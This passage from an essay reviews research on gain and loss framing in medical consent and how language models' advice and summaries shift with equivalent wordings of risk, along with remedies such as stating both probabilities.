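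Chwang's remedy is to debias the patient, so that he would make the same choice under any frame. The doctor could explain that the two rates are equivalent and that people respond to them differently. Chwang would make this a new standard for medicine, "informed and debiased consent". The debiasing needn't be perfect, just as doctors needn't teach patients chemistry before prescribing a drug. If a thorough explanation fails, an honest attempt might be enough, depending on how much understanding valid consent requires.

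Gelfand proposes something similar under the name "meta-nudge". The doctor tells her patient that hearing success rates makes people more likely to agree, hoping to return him to his state before the nudge. That aim makes sense only if the patient already had a settled attitude to risk. Gelfand relies on a study in which people corrected for priming once researchers pointed it out, which is weak support given how badly priming research has replicated. Gelfand says that nobody had tested the meta-nudge, and that it could have no effect or push patients the other way.

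Even successful debiasing might not give Chwang what he wants. He rejects the pie chart because a chart that suggests neither gain nor loss may still distort a patient's choice, but a choice that stays the same under every frame may be distorted too. A patient may refuse under every wording because he is terrified of hospitals, or consent under every wording because he never thinks about risk. Chwang considers a patient who would consent under every frame if told to think like a scientist and refuse under every frame if told to think like an insurance agent. He answers that there is no evidence that debiasing techniques conflict in this way, and that doctors could correct for the difference if they did. But they would first need to know which answer was closer to what the patient wanted.

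## Wordings that reduce the effect

A doctor can use a mixed frame, which states both parts of the outcome, as in "90 of 100 survive and 10 die". This includes the deaths that "90 survive" leaves out, so the patient doesn't have to subtract and can't read "90" as "at least 90".

According to Chwang, the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favour this solution, but Chwang has two doubts about it. A pessimistic patient might become more optimistic than he would want to be as soon as he hears the word "survive", whatever follows it. Patients may also fixate on the number they hear first, which would make the order of the numbers another frame. Researchers have tested the effect of order directly.

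### Stating both numbers

Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked people in Israel how willing they would be to recommend a driving instructor. In one experiment, 155 train passengers read that 85% of the instructor's students pass their test the first time, that 15% fail, or both facts in either order. Stating both facts hardly reduced the framing effect, since passengers who read about the passes first were still more willing to recommend the instructor than those who read about the failures first.

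Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, had much more success with 400 online participants. They described ground beef as 80% lean or 20% fat, and a basketball player as making 70% of his free throws or missing 30%. Some participants heard the descriptions instead of reading them, because a listener can't go back over a sentence and might forget half of it. The table gives the size of the framing effect (*d*) in each experiment. In the last column, the two versions differ only in which fact comes first.

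| | One fact stated | Both facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gamliel and Kreiner, written | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Kreiner and Gamliel, written | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Kreiner and Gamliel, spoken | 1.18 | 0.09 |

The average effect size across these results, weighted by the number of participants, is about 0.92 when the wording states one fact and 0.24 when it states both. In a choice between two options, these effects would correspond to splits of roughly 70% to 30% and 55% to 45%, respectively. A mixed frame therefore seems to remove most of the effect, but the results vary too much between experiments for the average to be precise.

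In a 2010 study by Bigman and colleagues, which Gamliel and Kreiner describe, participants read that a vaccine works against the virus strains behind 70% of cervical cancers, that it doesn't work against those behind 30%, or both. The vaccine's perceived effectiveness differed between the two one-sided wordings, but when participants read both facts, the order made no significant difference. The wording had little influence on whether people would recommend the vaccine, so the study doesn't settle whether stating both facts reduces framing effects on recommendations.

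Yeo recommends the mixed frame and dismisses the worry about order, saying there is evidence against order effects. That dismissal is too quick, given the train passengers' answers. Still, an order effect of 0.24 would be a much smaller problem than the one the mixed frame solves, and a doctor worried about it can repeat the numbers in the opposite order.

### Adding a picture

Showing people the other outcome is evidently not enough to make them consider it. In another of Gamliel and Kreiner's experiments, 141 students either read the instructor's pass or failure rate or saw it in a pie chart, with the stated outcome as a red slice and the rest as a faint outline. The framing effect was still 0.94 with the chart, compared with 1.08 with the text. The charts also made people more willing to recommend the instructor under both wordings.

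Pictures reduce the framing effect more when they give both outcomes similar prominence. Gamliel and Kreiner cite a 2010 study of health messages in which Garcia-Retamero and Galesic showed people the same graph whichever wording they read. These included bar charts, pie charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some coloured to show how many people an outcome affects). The graphs reduced the effect without eliminating it, and helped people with poor numerical skills most.

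Gamliel and Kreiner then combined the two remedies. They told 149 people that some of the instructor's students pass and some fail, and used a pie chart to show the proportions. When the chart highlighted only one outcome, the framing effect was 0.36 and not statistically significant. When it showed both outcomes in solid colours, the difference was −0.25, in the opposite direction and also not significant. Gamliel and Kreiner conclude that the effect disappears only if both the words and the picture represent both outcomes.

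This experiment doesn't provide enough support for that conclusion. Each group had fewer than 40 people, and the difference between the two kinds of chart fell just short of significance. The colours may also have cancelled out the effect of the wording. The outcome mentioned first was red and the other was green, so people who read about passes first saw them in red, a colour many associate with failure.

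### What a successful remedy shows

If a framing effect disappears once the speaker states both parts of the outcome, the single frame probably kept something out of the listener's mind, though it is harder to say what. In *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, Kreiner and Gamliel contrast two of the explanations for framing effects: neglect of the unstated outcome and the associations of the words. A mixed frame should help under either explanation, because adding "10 die" to a survival frame supplies both the neglected fact and some unpleasant associations.

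Giving both figures also changes what the patient can infer about his doctor, because she no longer hints at her opinion by choosing one of them. A mixed frame could therefore change his decision either by correcting his neglect of the deaths or by removing a sound clue that she favours the operation. The single frame left him in a faulty mental state only in the first case, so the mixed frame's success doesn't prove that the doctor who said "90 survive" was tricking him.

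Some separate evidence supports the role of attention. People judge a thing more favourably when asked how good it is than when asked how bad it is. Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner report in *The Role of Attention in Framing* that the question's wording can weaken the framing effect. This suggests that a doctor who has quoted the survival rate might restore some balance by asking her patient what worries him about the operation.

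If the framing effect persists when the options are described completely, missing information can't be its only cause. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay found that a gap of about 10 percentage points remained between frames when the disease problem and similar problems were described completely. Earlier studies had typically found no gap. DeKay suggests that this could be because most of them took place outside the United States or used different procedures (one showed videos of balls rolling down tracks). They also typically had fewer than 100 participants who read complete descriptions, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

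DeKay's complete descriptions differed from mixed frames because the two groups read different words. In the disease scenario, one group read how many people would be saved and how many would not be saved, and the other read how many would not die and how many would die. Both groups had all the numbers, so a missing number can't explain the remaining gap, but the words "saved" and "die" might. A mixed frame for the original 600-lives problem, such as "200 are saved and 400 die", would give everyone the same words, so only their order could vary. The doctor's "90 survive and 10 die" is also a mixed frame, so DeKay's result doesn't show that it would leave a gap of 10 points.

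### Whether the mixed frame is a fair benchmark

In the studies that allow a comparison, choices under a mixed frame are closer to those under the gain frame than to those under the loss frame.

In an experiment reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, which used a choice like the one in the lung cancer study, people who saw survival rates, alone or with mortality rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality rates. In DeKay's experiment, completing the description hardly changed the share who chose the gamble in the gain frame (from 24% to 25%) but reduced it in the loss frame from 48% to 35%. The two complete versions averaged 30%, about a quarter of the way from the original gain frame's 24% to the original loss frame's 48%.

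There is some evidence that the mortality wording, rather than the survival wording, causes the distortion. In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) gave 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia graphs showing how many patients would survive over time, how many would die, or both, with and without preventive surgery. People who saw only the mortality curves answered questions about the information less accurately than the other two groups. This suggests that equivalent descriptions can differ in how well people understand them, which is the kind of evidence Gelinas's reply to Hanna called for. The result may not apply to a sentence like "10 of 100 die", which is easier to read than a curve and which few patients would misunderstand.

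The conclusion also assumes that patients give death the right weight under a mixed frame, which none of these studies tested. The number "90" may make more of an impression than "10". Chwang's pessimist, who becomes too hopeful on hearing "survive", would make the same mistake under the survival and mixed wordings, so making the same choice under both would not be evidence that he had decided well.

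The mixed frame is a fair benchmark for the narrower question of how many more patients consent when the doctor leaves out the deaths. Suppose a hospital assigned the wordings at random and found that 80% of patients consented after "90 survive" and 70% after "90 survive and 10 die". The consent of at least one patient in ten would then depend on not hearing the second number, and the doctor would have to explain why they shouldn't hear it. If 80% consented either way, she would gain no consents by leaving it out. Neither result would show what the patients ought to choose, but either would give her a reason to state both numbers.

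### Exercises, instructions and warnings

A doctor can also change how her patient thinks about the figures. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008) gave 102 undergraduates three medical scenarios and asked some of them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. In two of the scenarios, the frame influenced the students who didn't make lists but had no significant influence on those who did. The exercise makes sense if the problem is neglect, because someone listing the disadvantages of surgery will probably think of dying.

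The students were young, though, and many surgical patients are older. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, tested a debiasing questionnaire with lung cancer scenarios that gave the odds in three formats. Younger adults showed a framing effect in two formats without the questionnaire and in none with it. Older adults showed an effect in one format without it and in two with it. The questionnaire clearly failed to protect older adults, although the increase may be due to chance. Older people who had received or provided care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less susceptible to the framing.

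In *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, Thomas and Millar (2011) found methods that reduced the effect in both age groups, though their problems involved hypothetical money rather than illness. In one problem, participants received $150 and chose between a sure gain of $270 and a 90% chance of gaining $300. In the other, they received $450 and chose between a sure loss of $30 and a 10% chance of losing $300. In both problems, the sure option leaves them with $420, and the gamble leaves them with $450 nine times out of ten and $150 otherwise.

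In the first experiment, 240 people made a series of such choices, with short tasks in between. The framing effect was smaller among those who multiplied amounts by probabilities in these tasks than among those who recalled earlier amounts. In the second, 272 people were told either to "think like a scientist" or to follow their gut reactions, and the effect was smaller among those told to think like a scientist. Part of that difference may have arisen because the gut-reaction instruction encouraged people to rely on first impressions.

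Chwang cites this second experiment as a reason for optimism about warnings, reasoning that if a brief instruction to think like a scientist helps, a full explanation of framing might help more. That is reasonable, but the instruction didn't mention framing, and Chwang concedes that pointing out a bias often fails to remove it. Teaching people to work out the unstated number doesn't reliably remove the effect either, since Chick, Reyna and Corbin's participants learned to do so and still showed it.

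Longer training may reduce the effect more. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that students and residents in Argentina were less affected by framing after a course than before it. They may have done better the second time partly because they recognised the kind of problem. The result also conflicts with the lung cancer study, in which statistically trained business students were as susceptible as patients. Even if such training works, a hospital can't offer it to everyone who needs an operation.

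### What risk-communication guidance recommends

Many hospitals give patients decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for a particular medical choice. The main quality criteria for these aids come from an international collaboration, and the latest version appears in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025). Under these criteria, a decision aid must show the positive and negative features of the options in a balanced way. A longer list of desirable but not essential features includes presenting probabilities in both positive and negative frames ("showing both survival and death rates") and using graphics that show both the people an outcome affects and the whole group they belong to.

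The standards come from a vote by 202 policy makers, patients, health professionals and researchers from 26 countries. A change needed 66% support in each of these four groups. The voters drew on a review of trials of decision aids and a set of expert papers from 2021. One of those papers, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, advises developers to use the same format for every option and to do the arithmetic for the reader. It aims to help developers avoid "accidental 'nudging'". Nine experts wrote it from their knowledge of the field, without a systematic search of the literature.

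Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, later compared the 2021 recommendations with 1,119 findings from 316 papers. The evidence strongly supported graphics that show the whole group, and it supported the concern that framing can bias people. None of the findings contradicted the recommendations, but the evidence for many of the recommendations was incomplete. The comparison was not fully independent, since Zikmund-Fisher was one of the nine experts.

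Most of the evidence concerns what people think and feel about a risk. Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found that gain and loss frames alter how likely an outcome seems and how people feel about it, as do icon arrays that show only the people affected. There is far weaker evidence that the way numbers are presented changes what people do or intend to do.

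A simple decision aid did not reliably reduce the framing effect in two experiments with 638 participants in total. Participants judged whether a patient with HIV should name someone to make medical decisions on his behalf, and positive wording made them favour the idea more strongly.

Few developers of decision aids use both frames. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 Dutch decision aids available in 2021 that met the international standards of the time. Of these, 160 gave probabilities as numbers and 91 used graphics such as icon arrays, but only 10 framed the outcomes neutrally.

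## How frames enter the advice and summaries of language models

A patient who has heard that 10 of 100 people die in an operation may ask a chatbot whether to have it. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Framing can affect the patient's decision through the model in three ways. The wording of his question can change the advice he gets, the model can change the frame of a document it summarises for him, and the model's own wording can influence him as a doctor's would.

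### The user's wording changes the advice

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, prompted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer as clinicians on medical cases covering ten cognitive biases. In the lung cancer case, the models recommended surgery 75% of the time when the case gave survival statistics and 12% when it gave mortality statistics. That gap of 63 percentage points is more than twice the one in the 1982 experiment with people. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models several times.

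Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested more recent models on a wider range of decisions. They prepared 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each one, a user is considering an important step, such as starting a treatment or investing savings in a friend's company, and asks what to do. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the user stated it in one of three ways. For a treatment with a 60% chance of success, these were:

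- *Neutral:* the estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%.
- *Gain:* there is a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive health outcome.
- *Loss:* there is a 40% chance that it will not.

The neutral version also mentions only the good outcome, so the main comparison is between the other two, which are logically equivalent. The rest of the question stayed the same. Each model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk from 1 to 5 and explain its answer briefly.

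Seven models gave valid answers to all three versions in 6,644 cases. In 2,153 of these (32.4%), the gain and loss wordings led to different recommendations.

| Advice after the gain wording | Advice after the loss wording | Cases | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 60% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| Uncertain or no | Yes or uncertain, respectively | 129 | 6% |
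| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 | 2% |

The models rarely reversed their advice completely, but at least 92% of the changes made it less favourable under the loss wording. They told a patient to refuse when they would otherwise have said the decision was uncertain, or they no longer clearly recommended going ahead.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and one of the smallest of the seven models, changed its advice most often (63%). The rate was 33% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Without GPT-4o-mini the average is about 27%, so the effect doesn't depend on one weak model. The developers have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

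Some of these changes could also be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and asked three of the models each question three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7% of comparisons and answers to opposite wordings in 34%, so most of the disagreement between opposite wordings came from the frame.

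The frame also affected how the replies read. Three people who didn't know which wording had produced which reply rated 140 pairs of replies on a five-point scale. Replies to the loss wording made the proposed step sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). A patient who uses the loss wording can therefore get a more worrying description of the treatment.

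Different advice isn't necessarily a mistake. People who are worried about a treatment may be more likely to mention its chance of failure, and a good adviser would take that worry into account. The scenarios also seldom included how much the user valued success or feared failure, so many of them had no single correct answer. But while the user's worry is relevant to whether the treatment suits him, it's less clear why the models should rate the treatment itself as riskier, as they did. Zhang and colleagues didn't tell the models that a template had fixed the wording. Telling them would test whether they were taking the wording as a hint from the user. Leong ran a similar test on people by telling them that a computer had picked a phrase.

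### Whether more information helps

Many chatbots can search the web or read documents, so they may have information beyond the user's question. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether extra information makes the wording matter less. They wrote four problems modelled on the 600-lives problem, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. One option was certain to save a third of what was at stake, and the other was a gamble that saved everything or nothing. Each problem came in a gain version ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain").

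Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none. The cards covered the options' cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who would be affected. The table shows the difference between the gain and loss wordings, in percentage points, in how often each model chose the sure option.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
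|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards than without them in every case except GPT-4o-mini with four cards, where it was larger. Before running most of the experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand decided that a gap would count as small only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only 2 of the 18 results with cards met that standard. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points with cards.

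Even the reductions may not mean that the models became less sensitive to the frame. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. Without cards, the models took the gamble mainly under the loss wording, so reasons against gambling would mostly change their choices under that wording. This would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the frame influenced the models as much as before. The prompt format also differed when there were cards to choose from. Cards that favoured neither option would give a clearer answer.

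Much of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one problem, the outbreak in which 400 people will die. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 73% of runs on that problem and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 97% of runs on every other problem. When Chandramouli and Gernand left out the outbreak, the gaps for both models fell to between 0 and 3 points. The models may have been repeating a pattern from the many published discussions of the 1981 problem. They may instead have been responding to the mention of deaths, which the other topics lacked, and that would matter more for medical advice.

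The gap also depended on the exact sentences. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the problems without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A developer who tests a chatbot with only one pair of sentences could easily conclude that it has a large framing problem or hardly any.

### Whether reasoning models resist framing

All six models in the card experiment answered directly, but reasoning models work through a problem in writing first. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the two kinds by giving 20 models choices between gambles for money. They report that ordinary conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, whereas reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training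 in mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

Ge and colleagues were measuring something other than equivalence framing, which explains the apparent conflict with the results for advice. One of their problems offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a sure gain of $3,500. Its "loss frame" offers an 80% chance of *losing* $5,000 or a sure *loss* of $3,500. A sensible person could prefer different options in the two versions because the outcomes differ, whereas "90 survive" and "10 die" describe the same outcome.

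Their formula for consistency takes this into account. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the proportions of answers that pick the gamble in the two versions, the score for a problem is:

- 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model gets the full score of 1 if it makes opposite choices in the two versions. The table applies the formula to three imaginary choosers.

| Chooser | When winning | When losing | Score |
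|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better average payoff | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains and takes it with losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |

The second chooser behaves as prospect theory predicts, and as most people did in the disease problem, but still gets a perfect score. That may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people were much less sensitive to framing than conversational models were. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model would make the same choice under two equivalent descriptions.

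Their other results are more informative. The reasoning models' choices closely matched those of an ideal agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. A model that calculates average payoffs should choose the same option however the problem is worded, as long as one option has a higher average, which was true of all three problems they used. The gamble above, for example, is worth $4,000 on average against a sure $3,500.

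The problems in the other studies had no such answer. In the outbreak problem, both options save 200 people on average, so the calculation favours neither. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the user gives a probability of success but usually not what success or failure would be worth to him. The model has to judge that itself, and the wording can influence its judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies. It was classed as a reasoning model with stable choices between gambles, yet its advice changed with the frame in 33% of cases. The type of problem can explain this difference, since the model was the same.

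Other studies fit this explanation. Kenneth Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested models on stories about risky decisions in sport, business and careers. It found no systematic difference between models that reason explicitly (o3 and Claude 4 in thinking mode) and those that don't. All the models showed the usual framing effect in the sports story and the reverse in the career story, which suggests that they were responding to the situation as well as the frame. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that when explicit rules governed a decision, emotional stories about the people involved did not significantly change the decisions of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Those stories weren't equivalent frames, but we would expect this result if wording matters little when a rule settles the answer.

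*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on 30 short problems covering framing and five other biases. The reasoning model did not show less bias in any family, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. An overall measure across six biases could hide a difference specific to framing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a patient can avoid framing effects by choosing a model that reasons for longer.

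The answer format may also affect whether a framing effect is visible. Zhang and colleagues let models answer "uncertain", and nearly all the changes they found involved that answer. A forced choice between two options would have hidden many of them. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives another example with Jev, an AI decision model that reports a probability for each option. In an edited version of a framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs, whatever the frame. But the loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave to the risky option by about 11 percentage points on average. This is the opposite of the usual human pattern and of Jev's response to the original problem.

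Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving the same reasoning models strictly equivalent wordings of problems that have a clearly better option and of problems that don't. If the explanation is right, the frame should matter mainly when no option is clearly better, as in most decisions about whether to have an operation.

### When a summary changes the frame

A patient may also give a model a long document, such as a hospital leaflet, and ask for the main points. The model's wording can differ from the original in several ways. Suppose the leaflet says that the operation relieves pain in most patients, that 10 of 100 die, and that recovery takes three months.

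- *Equivalent rewording:* the summary says that 90 of 100 survive.
- *Selection:* it leaves out the three-month recovery.
- *Tone:* it calls the operation "highly successful".

Only the first is a change between equivalent frames.

The main measurements combine all three. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, 2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed.

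| Model | Changed label, reviews | Changed label, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average was 21.9%. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, extended it to five model families and reports 26.4%. The four models in the table were small or old even in 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the summaries people now get from leading chatbots.

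As with the advice, most changes were to or from the middle category. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so these models tended to tone down praise. For every model, fewer than 3% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. With the interviews, changes were more often between neutral and negative, in both directions.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret a changed label. A customer praises a tablet's price, apps and appearance, complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and decides to return it. The summary mentions the apps, most of the complaints and the return. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary left out some of the praise, which is selection, but a reader could reasonably have called the original negative too, since it ends in disappointment.

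Classifier errors can also produce apparent changes. If the classifier mislabelled 8% of texts at random, it would register a change in about 15% of summaries that had kept the original tone. Three of the four models had roughly that rate on the product reviews. The true rate of distortion could therefore be well below the reported one, although random errors wouldn't explain why Phi-3-mini changed the label of reviews twice as often as the others.

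Models sometimes tone down praise, but Quan reports in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of hotel reviews sounded more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for poor hotels and those with few reviews. This too was a change in overall sentiment.

None of these studies measures how often a model turns a death rate into a survival rate. Researchers could measure this by giving models documents that state outcomes in a known frame and checking which numbers appear in the summaries. They wouldn't have to judge tone, and they could distinguish summaries that replace "10 die" with "90 survive" from those that give both figures or drop the statistic.

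### What people do after reading the model's words

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people's decisions depend on which of two equivalent wordings a language model uses for the same statistic. The closest evidence is about summaries that change more than the frame.

For the published version of their study, Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes customers as 32% more likely to buy after reading the summaries, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

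The researchers looked for summaries with extreme reframing, such as clearly negative reviews that had become positive, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. In the earlier version of the study, such reversals made up about 1 to 2% of the summaries. If only those summaries affected purchases, and each raised the chance of buying by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries would be less than 1 percentage point. The experiment shows that people act on a badly distorted summary, but not that ordinary summaries increase sales by a third.

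The distortion was also worse than a switch between equivalent frames, because a shopper who reads a favourable summary of an unfavourable review will misunderstand what the reviewer thought.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) used materials closer to the patient's case. People in a conversational setting faced a choice whose outcomes were described as either lives saved or lives lost. But the researchers adapted that wording from a standard problem, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model picks the frame.

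Leong's participants didn't discount a phrase that a computer had picked at random, so people probably wouldn't ignore a frame because a chatbot had written it. A chatbot's phrasing may seem more meaningful than a random choice, since it comes with apparent reasons and advice. Until someone tests AI-written survival rates directly, the experiments on human framing are a reasonable guide to how they would affect readers. Those experiments don't show whether people trust a chatbot's implied recommendation as much as a doctor's.

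The steps can also combine. A patient who types "10 of 100 die" may get more cautious advice than one who types "90 of 100 survive", and its wording may make the operation sound more dangerous. He would then have two new reasons to refuse, though both came from his own choice of words. Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion to escape the influence of his doctor's wording could still be influenced by it if he repeats what she said.

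### Making models less sensitive to frames

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the wording. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to identify the chances of both success and failure, and to base the advice on those and the facts of the case. In the conversational version of their test, this reduced the share of recommendations that changed with the wording from 34.2% to 22.8%.

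A general warning about bias may achieve less. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models to keep cognitive biases in mind while it responded to ten medical cases. Its replies became 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A doctor reading such a reply could easily mistake the discussion of bias for evidence that the model had avoided it.

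Zhang and colleagues had more success when they replaced the user's statement with a sentence giving both probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it will not. The share of recommendations that changed fell to 6.7%, and the difference in the models' risk ratings disappeared.

This is the mixed frame again. Zhang and colleagues turned the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, with the good outcome first. Because the two prompts were identical, no framing effect could remain, and the 6.7% is about what one would expect from asking a model the same question twice. The experiment doesn't show that a model treats the two numbers evenly once it has both. Testing that would require a second version with the bad outcome first, which Kreiner and Gamliel used with people.

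Having software rewrite the user's statement before the model answers is a good practical fix. Two patients with the same odds would then get the same advice more often. But the software would have to recognise every way of stating a risk, and it could remove a useful sign that the user is worried. Both patients could also get the same bad advice.

Other researchers have tried to change the model's internal processing. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal cases and conflicts between social roles. They reworded each case to bring out a particular value, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make the description more vivid. Most of these rewordings aren't logically equivalent to the originals. In one example, a post with a "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate",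 which changes the moral description much as "murder" and "obedience" do in Agamemnon's case.

The three models changed their decisions in 22 to 32% of cases, but ordinary paraphrases also caused many changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wording that brought out a value changed 40% of decisions, while a plain paraphrase changed 18%. More vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase.

An instruction to judge objectively made all three models less consistent. They changed their decisions in 51 to 53% of cases, about as often as if they had chosen at random between two options. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first didn't help. Zhang and colleagues' instruction worked better, perhaps because it told larger models which two numbers to look for.

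Hwang and colleagues' own method, VALIGN, alters the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They ask the model which values guide its decisions and record the pattern of internal activity the question produces. Next, they find the patterns that change most when a description becomes more vivid or stresses a different time horizon. When the model later makes a decision, they remind it to rely on its core values, strengthen the first pattern and remove the others. With VALIGN, all three models changed their decisions less often when the description changed, though the improvement was much larger in Llama than in Mistral. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so a developer could use it but a patient or hospital using a commercial chatbot could not.

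Attempts to keep summaries faithful have had small effects. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods for reducing various distortions. When Llama 3 8B summarised product reviews, the method that best preserved their sentiment made the model less likely to use negative words. It reduced the share of summaries with a changed sentiment label by less than one percentage point, and it made summaries more likely to focus on the beginning of a review. Suppressing negative words would be a poor choice for medical summaries, since it could favour "survive" over "die".

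The table compares the main attempts. The percentages measure different things in different studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Study | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State both probabilities in the question | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| Tell the model to consider both probabilities | Zhang and colleagues | The same three | 34.2% | 22.8% |
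| Tell the model to judge objectively | Hwang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% |
| Adjust internal activity (VALIGN) | Hwang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| | | Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| | | Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |
| Make negative words less likely | Alessa and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 13.6% |

In research on language models, "framing" often includes rewording that changes the meaning, so a method that works on one benchmark may not help with equivalent frames. *DeFrame* (2026), for instance, aims to make models less biased when a question is worded positively or negatively. In one of its pairs, the first question is which of two people was teaching the other to use a phone, and the second is which was uncomfortable using it. The answers may be related, but neither answer follows from the other.

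Most of these methods aim to make a model respond consistently when the same prompt is worded differently, but a patient also depends on how the reply is worded. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the advice stayed the same, not whether the reply gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure. A chatbot could pass their test by recommending the operation under either wording, yet tell every patient only that 90 of 100 survive.

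## Judging an AI system's wording: developers' rules, law and a worked case

A chatbot that tells every patient that 90 of 100 survive, and never mentions that 10 die, makes no false statement. Developers and lawmakers have written rules that bear on whether this is acceptable. Most of those rules depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a program that may have picked up its wording from its training text.

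### Developers' rules

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company states that Claude should never try to create false impressions, even through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" or "misleading implicature".

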